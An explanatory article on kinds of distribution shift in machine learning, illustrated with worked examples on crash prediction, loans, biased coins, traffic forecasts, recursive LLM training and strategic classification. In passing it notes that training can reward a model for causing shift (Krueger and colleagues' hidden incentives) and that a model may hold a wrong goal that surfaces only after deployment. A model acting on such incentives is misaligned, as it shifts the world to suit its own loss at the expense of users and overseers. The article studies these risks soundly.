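# Ordinary, performative, strategic and auto-induced distribution shift: how they differ and which of them is an alignment risk

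## What distribution shift is, and the ordinary kind that no model causes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning system was trained on and the data it is later used on. Standard training methods assume there is no such difference. When there is one, a system that performed well in tests can make many more mistakes in use, even though its code hasn't changed. Shifts have various causes. Winter arrives, and a model trained on summer roads has to handle snow. A lender starts using software to judge loan applications, and applicants find out which criteria it uses. A news site's recommender system shows people so much of one topic that their tastes change. These cases can look alike to someone who only compares the old data with the new. But they matter differently for AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend,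 because in some of them the training process rewards the system for causing the change.

### Learners, losses and distributions

A learner is a program that adjusts its parameters, which are internal numbers, until it does well on a set of examples. The resulting rule for turning an input into a prediction is called a model. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input x with an outcome y, also called a label. For instance, x might describe a road journey (speed, hour, road surface) and y might record whether the journey ended in a crash. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and training lowers the average loss. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. In reinforcement learning, the learner instead takes actions and receives a reward, a number that training increases.

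Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution, P(x, y), and the deployment distribution, Q(x, y). P gives the probability of each pair of input and outcome in the training data, and Q gives the same probabilities for the time and place in which people use the model. Users care about the expected loss under Q, but the learner has only examples from P. If the two distributions are the same, a low loss on enough examples from P is good reason to expect a low loss in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defined distribution shift this way under the name "dataset shift". Earlier literature had called the same idea "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", among other names.

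### Which part of the data changed

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is given the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between the two ways according to whether the input causes the outcome or the outcome causes the input. Road conditions cause crashes, so the first way suits a crash predictor. A disease causes its symptoms, so the second suits a diagnostic system, which predicts the disease from the symptoms.

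Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). The name "covariate shift" goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which considered cases such as sample surveys, where respondents differ from the population. Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same, as when more people have a disease but it produces the same symptoms. Concept shift is a change in the relation between x and y. For example, if cars get better brakes, the same speeds on the same roads lead to fewer crashes. In diagnostic problems, concept shift means that P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same. Both factors can also change at once, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought rare and, in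 2012, impossible to solve.

Label shift is easy to misread, and some invented numbers help. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 5% of patients have flu, about 30% of those who cough have it. In an epidemic, with flu at 30%, the figure is about 77%. The disease works exactly as before, and yet both P(x) and P(y|x) have moved. (The closing summary of Moreno-Torres and colleagues' paper describes label shift as leaving P(y|x) alone, which contradicts their own formal definition. The formal definition is the one to keep.)

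Now suppose the clinic has no test results yet and can only count coughs, and the share of patients with a cough has risen from 13.5% to 31%. If this is label shift, 30% of patients have flu, but if it is covariate shift, with the chance of flu given a cough unchanged, about 10% do. The cough counts are equally consistent with both. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, makes the general point that without outcomes from deployment, no amount of data can distinguish the two, so the analyst has to make an assumption, usually about causation.

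So the data at hand may not show which part changed, and knowing which part changed would still not explain why. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn against confusing the types of shift with their causes, but they group two very different causes under "non-stationary environments". One is seasonal change, which disrupts a model that classifies satellite images but would happen without it. The other is a spammer who reacts to the existing filter by rewriting messages to get past it.

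### What caused the change, and did training reward it?

These cases are better sorted by what caused the change, and whether training rewarded the learner for causing it, than by the split into factors. The table shows both for each of the four notions in common use.

| Notion | What caused the change? | Did training reward the learner for causing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (exogenous) shift | Something that would have happened had the model never gone into use | No: the learner did not cause it |
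| Performative shift | The deployment of the model, by whatever route | Open: it depends on how training works |
| Strategic shift | The people or firms that the model judges, who change their behaviour or data to get a better decision | Open, for the same reason |
| Auto-induced shift | The learner's own predictions or actions | Open: where the answer is yes, the shift is incentivised |

Every row except the first overlaps with another. Researchers usually treat strategic shift as a special case of performative shift, and a change that a recommender system causes in its readers is both performative and auto-induced. The first row is also the only one where the answer to the first question settles the second. A mild winter lowers a crash predictor's loss, but no setting of the predictor's parameters can cause a mild winter, so training can't reinforce parameters for causing one.

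### The crash predictor

Distribution shift is ordinary if the data would have changed even if the model had never been used. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish shift that an algorithm causes from shift that would occur "even if the learner were not present". Their example of the latter is a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and is then used on snowy roads.

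Put invented numbers on it. The predictor errs on 2% of journeys on dry roads and on 20% of journeys on snow. It had little snow to learn from: 95% of its training journeys were on dry roads and 5% on snow, say from a mountain pass in June. Its average error under training conditions is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1.0% = 2.9%

In winter 40% of journeys are on snow, and the average becomes

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 1.2% + 8.0% = 9.2%

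The error rate has more than tripled only because the mix of surfaces changed; the predictor is no worse on either one than it was in June.

That makes it covariate shift, provided the road surface is among the predictor's inputs. Suppose instead that the only input is speed, and that at a given speed 1% of journeys on dry roads end in a crash and 6% of those on snow (these figures are also invented). The crash rate at that speed is then 1.25% with the training mix and 3% with the winter mix. P(y|x) has changed, so the same snowfall now counts as concept shift. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves a general version of this. When inputs are dropped or merged, covariate shift is guaranteed to remain covariate shift only if the remaining inputs hold all the information about the outcome that the full set held. A developer who assumes covariate shift is therefore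 also assuming that the model's inputs include whatever matters about the weather. Label shift remains label shift even when inputs are dropped or merged.

### Reweighting the old data

If P(y|x) really is the same, summer records are enough to work out how the predictor will do in winter. The trick is to multiply the loss on each training example by an importance weight,

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is how much more common such an input is in deployment than in training. For dry roads the weight is 0.60/0.95, about 0.63. For snow it is 0.40/0.05 = 8. Each snowy journey in the records counts eight times, each dry one counts for less than one, and the weighted average comes out right:

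0.95 × 0.63 × 2% + 0.05 × 8 × 20% ≈ 9.2%

The weighting works because P(x) · w(x) = Q(x), so the weight replaces the training frequency with the deployment frequency. The developer needs to know how common snow is in winter but doesn't need any winter crash records. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the same method for cross-validation, which estimates a model's error using parts of the training data that the learner has not used. In that setting, the weighted estimate approaches the true error as the sample grows.

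Shimodaira found that whether to train with the weights, and not just evaluate with them, depends on whether the family of models contains the truth. In the limit of a large sample, Q(x)/P(x) is the best weight if every model in the family is too simple, and ordinary unweighted fitting is best if the family contains the truth. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies somewhere between the two. For example, a predictor with a single speed threshold for all surfaces has to compromise between dry roads and snow, and the weights move the compromise towards snow. A predictor with a separate threshold for each surface doesn't have to compromise.

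The method fails altogether if the training data contain no snow, since the weight for snow is then 0.40 divided by zero. Tasche's paper on invariance assumptions formally states the condition that whatever can occur in deployment must also have had some chance of occurring in training. Lenders have this problem when they refuse every applicant below some cut-off, because they then have no repayment records from such people to reweight.

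*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, treats the two situations as different problems. In subpopulation shift, training and deployment share the same groups in different proportions, as with the dry and snowy roads. In domain generalisation, the groups are new. For example, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and must then work in another hospital, or it learns to recognise animals from some camera traps and gets pictures from traps elsewhere. Importance weights can help, at best, only with subpopulation shift. Either kind of shift can make a model perform much worse. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although its training data included both regions. The training methods then available for dealing with shift did not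 close the gaps across the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't show how often ordinary shift matters, because Koh and colleagues picked datasets on which shift did harm. They also list datasets on which it did not, including restaurant and shop reviews by different users in different years.

Weighting can also be unreliable when snow is present but scarce. Among 1,000 training journeys with the invented mix, 50 are on snow, and those 50 carry 40% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights over the sum of their squares), the 1,000 weighted journeys hold about as much information as 280 unweighted ones. With two snowy journeys instead of 50, each would have a weight of 200. Those two would then carry 40% of the total weight, so the result would depend heavily on chance. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature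 Views* (2017) makes the same point about importance weighting in general: on a finite sample, the predictor can depend on a handful of examples, or on one. Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that the weights have an upper limit, or that the analyst knows them exactly. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), both assumptions often fail in practice.

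Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, point out that large neural networks can fit every training example perfectly. If a network gets all the dry journeys and all the snowy ones right, there is no trade-off between them for the weights to change, so the weights can only have an effect through the details of how training proceeds. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, accept that the weights often do little but attribute this to the loss function. The usual classification losses shrink exponentially as the network's margin m, roughly its confidence in the right answer, grows. Eight times e^(−m) is the same as e^(−(m − 2.08)), so a weight of 8 amounts to subtracting about 2 from the margin, which suggests that the weight matters less and less as training increases the margin.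 If the loss instead shrinks like a power of m, the weight rescales the margin by a constant factor, and this effect persists as the margin grows. Their proof that such losses do better covers only simple linear models under label shift, but neural network experiments on two datasets support it.

Reweighting the old data doesn't help with concept shift. If new tyres halve the crash rate on snow, the old records no longer reflect the risk, however they are weighted, and the developer needs new ones. Reweighting also doesn't rule out that the system learned a wrong goal in training that becomes visible only when conditions change.

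### Drift in what people ask language models

The prompts that people type into language models are one example of drifting data. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured this drift with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models that people shared in return for free access between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept 479,000 opening prompts in English, with the models' replies, and sorted them by time (twelve equal "months"), by user group (based on how early people arrived and how much they wrote) and by place (nine cities and regions, including California and Tokyo). This gave 192 pairings of training data with evaluation data from a later month, another group or another place.

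Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three fairly small open models (Llama3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the evaluation prompts. In each comparison, both models answered 100 prompts and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They measured the drift with MAUVE, among other scores. MAUVE runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more alike two bodies of text are. Random samples from the whole collection score 0.96 against each other.

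| Data differ by | Similarity (MAUVE) | Shifted model loses to oracle | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Seegmiller and Preum's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. It combines a modest disadvantage over time with a near-total one between groups and places. Measured similarity does not explain this difference, since user groups resemble each other more than months do, yet models moved between groups lose about twice as often as models moved between months. Some of the difference probably comes from the study's design. The oracle for a given month trains on all months up to and including that one, so its data overlap in period with those of the model it is compared with, while the oracle for a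 group or place trains on that group or place alone. The evidence is clearer within the time comparison, where both the drift and the losses grew as the gap between training and evaluation lengthened.

Seegmiller and Preum call the drift "natural", but some of it may not be ordinary under the counterfactual test. They read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of difference and noticed that later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format, which they connect with people's growing familiarity with what models can do. That familiarity depends on chatbots being deployed, so the OpenAI models that answered these users may well have caused some of the drift. The 81 fine-tuned models never interacted with WildChat users, so all of the drift is exogenous for them.

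### Exogenous to which model?

The counterfactual test compares the data that arrived, Q, with the data that would have arrived without the model, Q₀. The change from P to Q₀ is the ordinary part of the shift, and the change from Q₀ to Q is the part that the model caused. The two changes can go in opposite directions. Suppose the crash predictor starts to send warnings, and enough drivers stay at home that snowy journeys make up 30% of the winter total instead of 40%. The recorded rise from 5% to 30% then combines an ordinary rise of 35 points with a model-caused fall of 10. Nobody observes Q₀, so separating the two parts requires an experiment or a good comparison group. If the shift is purely ordinary, Q is the same whichever model one deploys, so the distribution map, the function from deployed models to the resulting data, is constant.

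Whether a shift counts as ordinary depends on which model one removes in the thought experiment. Suppose a lender introduces a credit model that offers better terms to careful borrowers, and many of them leave a rival lender, whose own model then has to assess a riskier set of applicants. The careful borrowers would leave even without the rival's model, so by Krueger and colleagues' test the change is ordinary shift for the rival. For the lender whose model drew them away, the same change is an effect of deployment. WildChat contains a similar case. In the ninth month, a user asks the chatbot to write prompts for Midjourney, another company's image generator. OpenAI's models alone did not cause whatever part of the drift comes from such requests.

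Whether a shift is exogenous can also depend on history. If the second lender built its model only because the first lender's model had been turning good customers away, the exodus is no longer exogenous to either model. The answer also depends on what the model is compared with, since a loan officer with a rulebook would also have driven some applicants off. The same ambiguity arises within a single bank that replaces its credit model every year. Last year's model has already discouraged or coached some of the applicants this year's model will score. That change is exogenous to the new model but not to the series of models taken together as one learner.

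## Shift caused by deploying a model

When a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, the bank usually charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some people default who would have repaid at a lower rate. The bank's new records then differ from those used to train the model. This shift is performative because deploying the model caused it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence that performs an action, such as an apology or a promise.

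### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Standard machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. The paper drops that assumption and does not specify how deployment changes the distribution, so the map covers banks that raise their rates, drivers who follow a navigation app, and applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score.

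A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. If Risk(θ, Q) is the expected loss of model θ on a distribution Q, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

When the data depend on the model, "the best model" can mean two different things. A model φ is performatively stable if, for every model θ,

Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ))

and it is performatively optimal if, for every model θ,

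Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable model has the lowest risk of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so a developer who retrained on those data would get the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which measures each model on the data that its own deployment would produce. An optimal model's performative risk is therefore never higher than a stable model's. If the data distribution D(θ) is the same for every model θ, both conditions reduce to having the lowest ordinary risk.

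Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The developer collects data while the current model is in use, fits a new model to them and sees whether it does any better. Checking optimality would take the data that every other model would have produced, which the developer can't collect without deploying those models. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces give no reason to doubt it, even though a different model might do much better on the data it would produce.

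### Can a public forecast come true?

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and so changes the outcome. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied that a public forecast can come true despite its effects if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

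Suppose the forecast is a single number p between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome, also between 0 and 1, that follows when someone publishes p. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. Because R(p) is between 0 and 1, R(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. If R has no jumps, R(p) − p must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating because drivers switch to a road that is predicted to be clear and fill it up. Suppose that when a navigation service forecasts that a bridge will be filled to a fraction p of its capacity, the actual fraction is 0.9 − 0.6p (the numbers are invented). If the service forecasts 90%, so many drivers avoid the bridge that it is only 36% full, and if it forecasts 0%, the bridge is 90% full. But a forecast of 56.25% comes true, since 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625.

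If drivers' behavior changes abruptly at some forecast value, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose that a forecast of 0.5 or more makes all drivers avoid the bridge, leaving it empty, and that any lower forecast makes them all take it, filling it. No forecast then comes true. Perdomo and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that a stable model does not always exist.

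Randomising gets around the difficulty, in a sense. The service could announce 0.499 on half of all days and 0.5 on the other half. The bridge would then be full half the time, almost exactly matching the average forecast, and no test that treats 0.499 and 0.5 as nearly the same number would find an error. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that forecasters can efficiently find randomised predictions that pass a chosen set of such tests, however abruptly outcomes respond, as long as outcomes are bounded and the predictions affect only outcomes, not inputs. For whole economies, however, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

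A calibrated forecast can still be a poor one when it influences the outcome. For example, a candidate might be certain to win if her forecast probability of winning is above one half, certain to lose if it is below one half, and equally likely to win or lose if it is exactly one half. A forecast of one half is then perfectly calibrated, because she wins as often as it implies. But its average squared error is 0.25, and every other forecast has a lower error. A forecast of 0.9, for instance, has an error of only 0.01. Perdomo proves that calibrated predictions can have the highest possible performative risk, even if they pass every bounded test of calibration.

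### A coin whose bias depends on the prediction

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability and optimality with a biased coin. The input X is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is

½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the coin. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A developer who ignores the feedback and fits the model to the coin as it was before deployment gets θ = μ. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

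The figures below come from setting μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 in these formulas. The performative risk is then 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | Resulting chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The ordinary model's predictions are too cautious because they don't account for their own effect on the coin. The stable model's predictions are exactly right for the coin that its deployment produces. The optimal model has the lowest loss, even though its predictions are off by almost seven percentage points.

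This is because expected squared loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between the prediction and the true chance of heads. The second is the true chance times one minus itself, which measures how unpredictable the coin is and which no prediction can avoid. For the stable model, the first part is zero and the second is 0.1875. Moving to the optimal model adds 0.0044 to the first part because the prediction is inaccurate, but takes 0.0086 off the second because the coin now lands heads more reliably. Someone who wanted accurate probabilities would prefer the stable model, even though its loss is higher.

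### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with shift by retraining, whatever caused it. In repeated retraining, each new model is the best fit to the data that the last deployed model produced:

next θ = the model that minimises Risk(·, D(current θ))

For the coin, the best fit to the data from model θ is μ + εθ. Repeated retraining from the ordinary solution gives models of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.25 rather than the optimal value of 0.333.

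Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

The theorem depends on three quantities, which between them determine how far one model's data can pull the next model away.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

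The smoothness, β, limits how strongly a change in the data affects training. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction and steepness of its slope. If a data point moves by some amount, the gradient changes by at most β times that amount. Perdomo and colleagues also apply the same limit when the parameters change.

The loss must be a bowl-shaped function of the parameters, and the strong convexity, γ, is the bowl's minimum curvature. The flatter the bowl is, the farther a small tilt can move its lowest point.

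Together they imply that if two deployed models are some distance apart, the models fitted to their data are at most εβ/γ times that distance apart. If this factor is below 1, each round brings the current model closer to the stable one. In the coin example, γ and β both equal 2, so the factor is ε, and the remaining distance shrinks to a fifth each round.

The bridge forecasts also have a threshold of 1, and their sensitivity is 0.6. If a service starts at 0.9 and always publishes the last outcome as its next forecast, its forecasts will be 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.49 and so on, approaching 0.5625. If the share of the bridge that fills is instead 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would come true, but retraining from 0.9 alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Retraining can therefore fail to find a correct forecast even when continuity guarantees that one exists.

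Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Suppose that θ lies between −1 and 1, every outcome y equals εθ, and the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ and so has no curvature. If y is positive, the best θ is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and then the best θ is +1. Retraining keeps jumping between these extremes however small ε is, unless it starts at exactly zero. Such counterexamples don't show that retraining usually fails when the theorem's conditions aren't met. Large neural networks don't meet those conditions, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters.

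### Converging to the worst model

A stable model can perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable model lies within a distance 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that L is often so large that the bound guarantees nothing, and gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

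In their example, deploying model θ makes every data point z equal to εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The performative risk is therefore (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If θ is a single parameter between −1 and 1, with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the performative risk is −0.25θ² (this and the numbers that follow are calculated from the formulas). The negative sign doesn't matter, since adding a constant to every loss would remove it without changing which model is best.

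Suppose the developer starts with θ = 1, the optimal model, which has a risk of −0.25. Deploying it makes z equal to 0.75. On those data the best model is θ = 0.75, with a loss of −0.281, so retraining seems to offer an improvement. But once the developer deploys the new model, z falls to 0.5625 and the loss rises to −0.141, which is worse than before retraining. In every later round, too, the new model has a lower loss than the old one on the existing data, but a higher loss once deployed than the old one had in use. The models converge to θ = 0, where the performative risk is at its maximum.

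For this problem, retraining converges to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Every value in that range satisfies the convergence theorem's condition, so a developer who has checked the condition can still get the worst model. Miller and colleagues chose the loss and the map to show that this can happen, and their result doesn't show how often it happens in real systems.

### Loans, and shifts that do the model no good

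Loans are the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to actual defaults (these numbers are invented). The bank first predicts 10%, but 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. The predictions converge to 20%, where they match actual defaults exactly and twice as many people default as would have at the lowest interest rate.

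The model's effect on its data raises its loss, measured here by squared error. A correct prediction of 10% for borrowers at the lowest rate would have had an expected loss of 0.09. After deployment, the first model's loss is 0.13. At the stable point it is 0.16, because defaults at 20% are harder to predict than defaults at 10%.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a medical version. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, partly because of the prediction. The paper contrasts this with models that predict which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. Staff follow up with high-risk patients, fewer of them return, and the predictions turn out wrong because the follow-up worked.

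Kehrenberg and colleagues give a similar example from American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate in order to help them. Suppose that the model correctly gives some pupils a 60% chance of failing to graduate, and that tutoring then cuts that chance to 30%. The expected squared error on those pupils rises from 0.24 to 0.30. The model's measured performance falls because the school achieved the shift it wanted.

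Deploying a model can also happen to improve its score. Deploying the ordinary coin model reduces its loss from 0.21, on the undisturbed coin, to 0.194, because the feedback makes the coin more predictable. Whether a performative shift helps or harms a model's score depends on how the world responds. Repeated retraining favours neither result, because in each round the developer chooses the model with the lowest loss on existing records, without considering the records each candidate would produce.

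Performative shift can change the distribution of inputs (covariate shift) or the relationship between inputs and outcomes (concept shift). In Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a triage system causes covariate shift by altering which patients come to a hospital, and successful follow-up after discharge causes concept shift. As with snow and the crash predictor, the type of shift can depend on which inputs the model has. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could handle its interest-rate problem by predicting default separately for each interest rate. If the chance of default at a given rate stays the same, the feedback changes only how often each rate occurs, so it becomes covariate shift.

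### Maps with a memory

The basic distribution map is stateless, meaning that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before. It leaves out ordinary shift, such as that caused by a recession between two deployments, and history, such as the lingering effect of last year's credit model on this year's applicants.

The delay varies. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, traffic probably settles into a new pattern within hours of a change in recommended routes, whereas borrowers may take years to learn how a lender's model treats them. They describe an extension that replaces the distribution map with a transition map, Tr(θ, Q), which gives the next distribution based on the deployed model θ and the current distribution Q. If the developer keeps the same model in place and the distribution converges, the limit serves as a long-run distribution map.

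Suppose instead that the coin moves only half of the remaining way towards its new bias in each round. The model with θ = 0.25 eventually adds 0.05 to the chance of heads when X = +1, but only 0.025 after one round and 0.0375 after two. A developer who measured the effect after one round would miss half of it. Stability then requires that the distribution has stopped moving under the deployed model and that this model is the best one for that distribution.

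Very little of this theory has been tested on real data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying one model after another in the real world. Doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it would reveal the map only for the models that were deployed. Experiments instead use synthetic data or add an assumed reaction to a real dataset. The assumption that people respond to a model's exact parameters is also usually unrealistic. Drivers respond to the route they are shown, so two models that recommend the same routes should have the same effect on traffic even if their parameters differ. Kehrenberg and colleagues review variants of the theory in which people respond to a model's outputs instead.

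### Models trained on their own output

Language models can change their training data even when nobody reacts to a prediction. People publish text that the models wrote, developers collect it from the web, and later models train partly on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat such loops as a form of repeated retraining. They cite a proof that generative models trained on their own output converge if the share of generated data is small enough. This condition resembles the limit on sensitivity.

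Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) varied that share experimentally in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They fine-tuned small language models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) on human-written posts and had them write new ones. They added the generated posts to a pool along with fresh human posts, then trained the next generation on a sample from the pool. Each chain ran for 20 generations. Every generation began with a fresh base model, so only the data carried over from one generation to the next. Old posts stayed in the pool, which gives this experiment the kind of memory that the basic map lacks.

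On one collection of tweets, the quality and diversity of the generated posts hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new data was synthetic. The losses were larger at an eighth and larger again at a quarter, then stayed about the same from a half upwards. But the losses were small at every share for one Reddit collection and for tweets by US senators, and on Wikipedia text they were largest at intermediate shares. These results don't identify a single safe share. A larger language model scored the quality of the posts, so the quality results also depend on how that model scores.

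Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a more extreme loop in which one model trained repeatedly on its own text. They first trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, each continuing the opening words of a human-written one, and trained on those. The researchers repeated this for five rounds, discarding the old synthetic text each time.

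| Measure | After training on human text | After five rounds on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the current training data (lower is better) | 16.07 | 10.55 |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 42.14 | 32.08 |
| Gap between men and women in recognising professions | 13.18 | 19.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so the model kept improving on the measure closest to its training objective. Meanwhile, it lost general knowledge, and the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions grew. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.84 while the MMLU score barely moved. But in a second version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell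 to 13.45, while the MMLU score dropped to 24.63, about what guessing would achieve. Results from a single small model trained on one kind of text are also weak evidence about the much larger models in commercial use.

The fall in perplexity is not clear evidence of a gain from the shift, because the training data changed in every round and the scores therefore come from different texts. Some of the fall probably also comes from the extra training. When Proskurina and colleagues started each round from the original model instead of the previous round's, perplexity fell only from 16.07 to 15.64. Any part of the fall due to easier text is a by-product, because each round trained the model to fit biographies that were already written, and the loss did not depend on the biographies the model would write next.

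## Shift caused by the people a model judges

Strategic shift happens when people change their behaviour or their data to get a better decision from a model. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, so a school could use it to select pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books would then be a much weaker predictor of how well a child does at school. Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions.

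### A game between a decision-maker and the people it judges

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for every possible set of features. A person with features x can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Changing the decision from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to a rejected person, so they change their features if the cost of reaching some accepted x′ is less than 2. Everyone else keeps their original features. Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision on the new features is correct for the original features.

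The two players have separate payoffs, but both can gain from the same outcome, as when a good college admits a good student. Jury moves first and can't change its rule afterwards, which makes this a Stackelberg game. Jury can therefore choose a rule that takes into account how people will respond.

### The credit cut-off

Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only applicants who start with 60 or more repay their loans. Suppose also that approval is worth 1 to an applicant and each added point costs 0.1. Applicants will then raise their scores by up to 10 points to get a loan.

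If applicants didn't respond to the cut-off, the lender would make no mistakes by setting it at 60. Once they know about it, those who score between 50 and 60 raise their scores to 60. The lender then approves half of all applicants instead of 40%, and the extra 10% all default. With a cut-off of 70, only people who started above 60 find it worthwhile to move up, so the lender's decisions are right again. But applicants who started between 60 and 70 now have to pay an average of 0.5 each for extra points to get a loan they would have repaid anyway. Applicants spend the same total amount under both cut-offs, but raising the cut-off to 70 shifts that spending from future defaulters to reliable borrowers.

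In 2019 Milli and colleagues proposed measuring what qualified people lose by the "social burden", the least effort a qualified person would need for approval, whether or not she makes it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead counts only the effort she actually makes. At a cut-off of 70, both measures average 0.125 per qualified applicant. If the lender raises the cut-off to 75, applicants between 60 and 65 give up, because approval now takes more effort than it is worth to them, and the lender wrongly refuses them. The effort actually made still averages 0.125, while the social burden rises to about 0.28.

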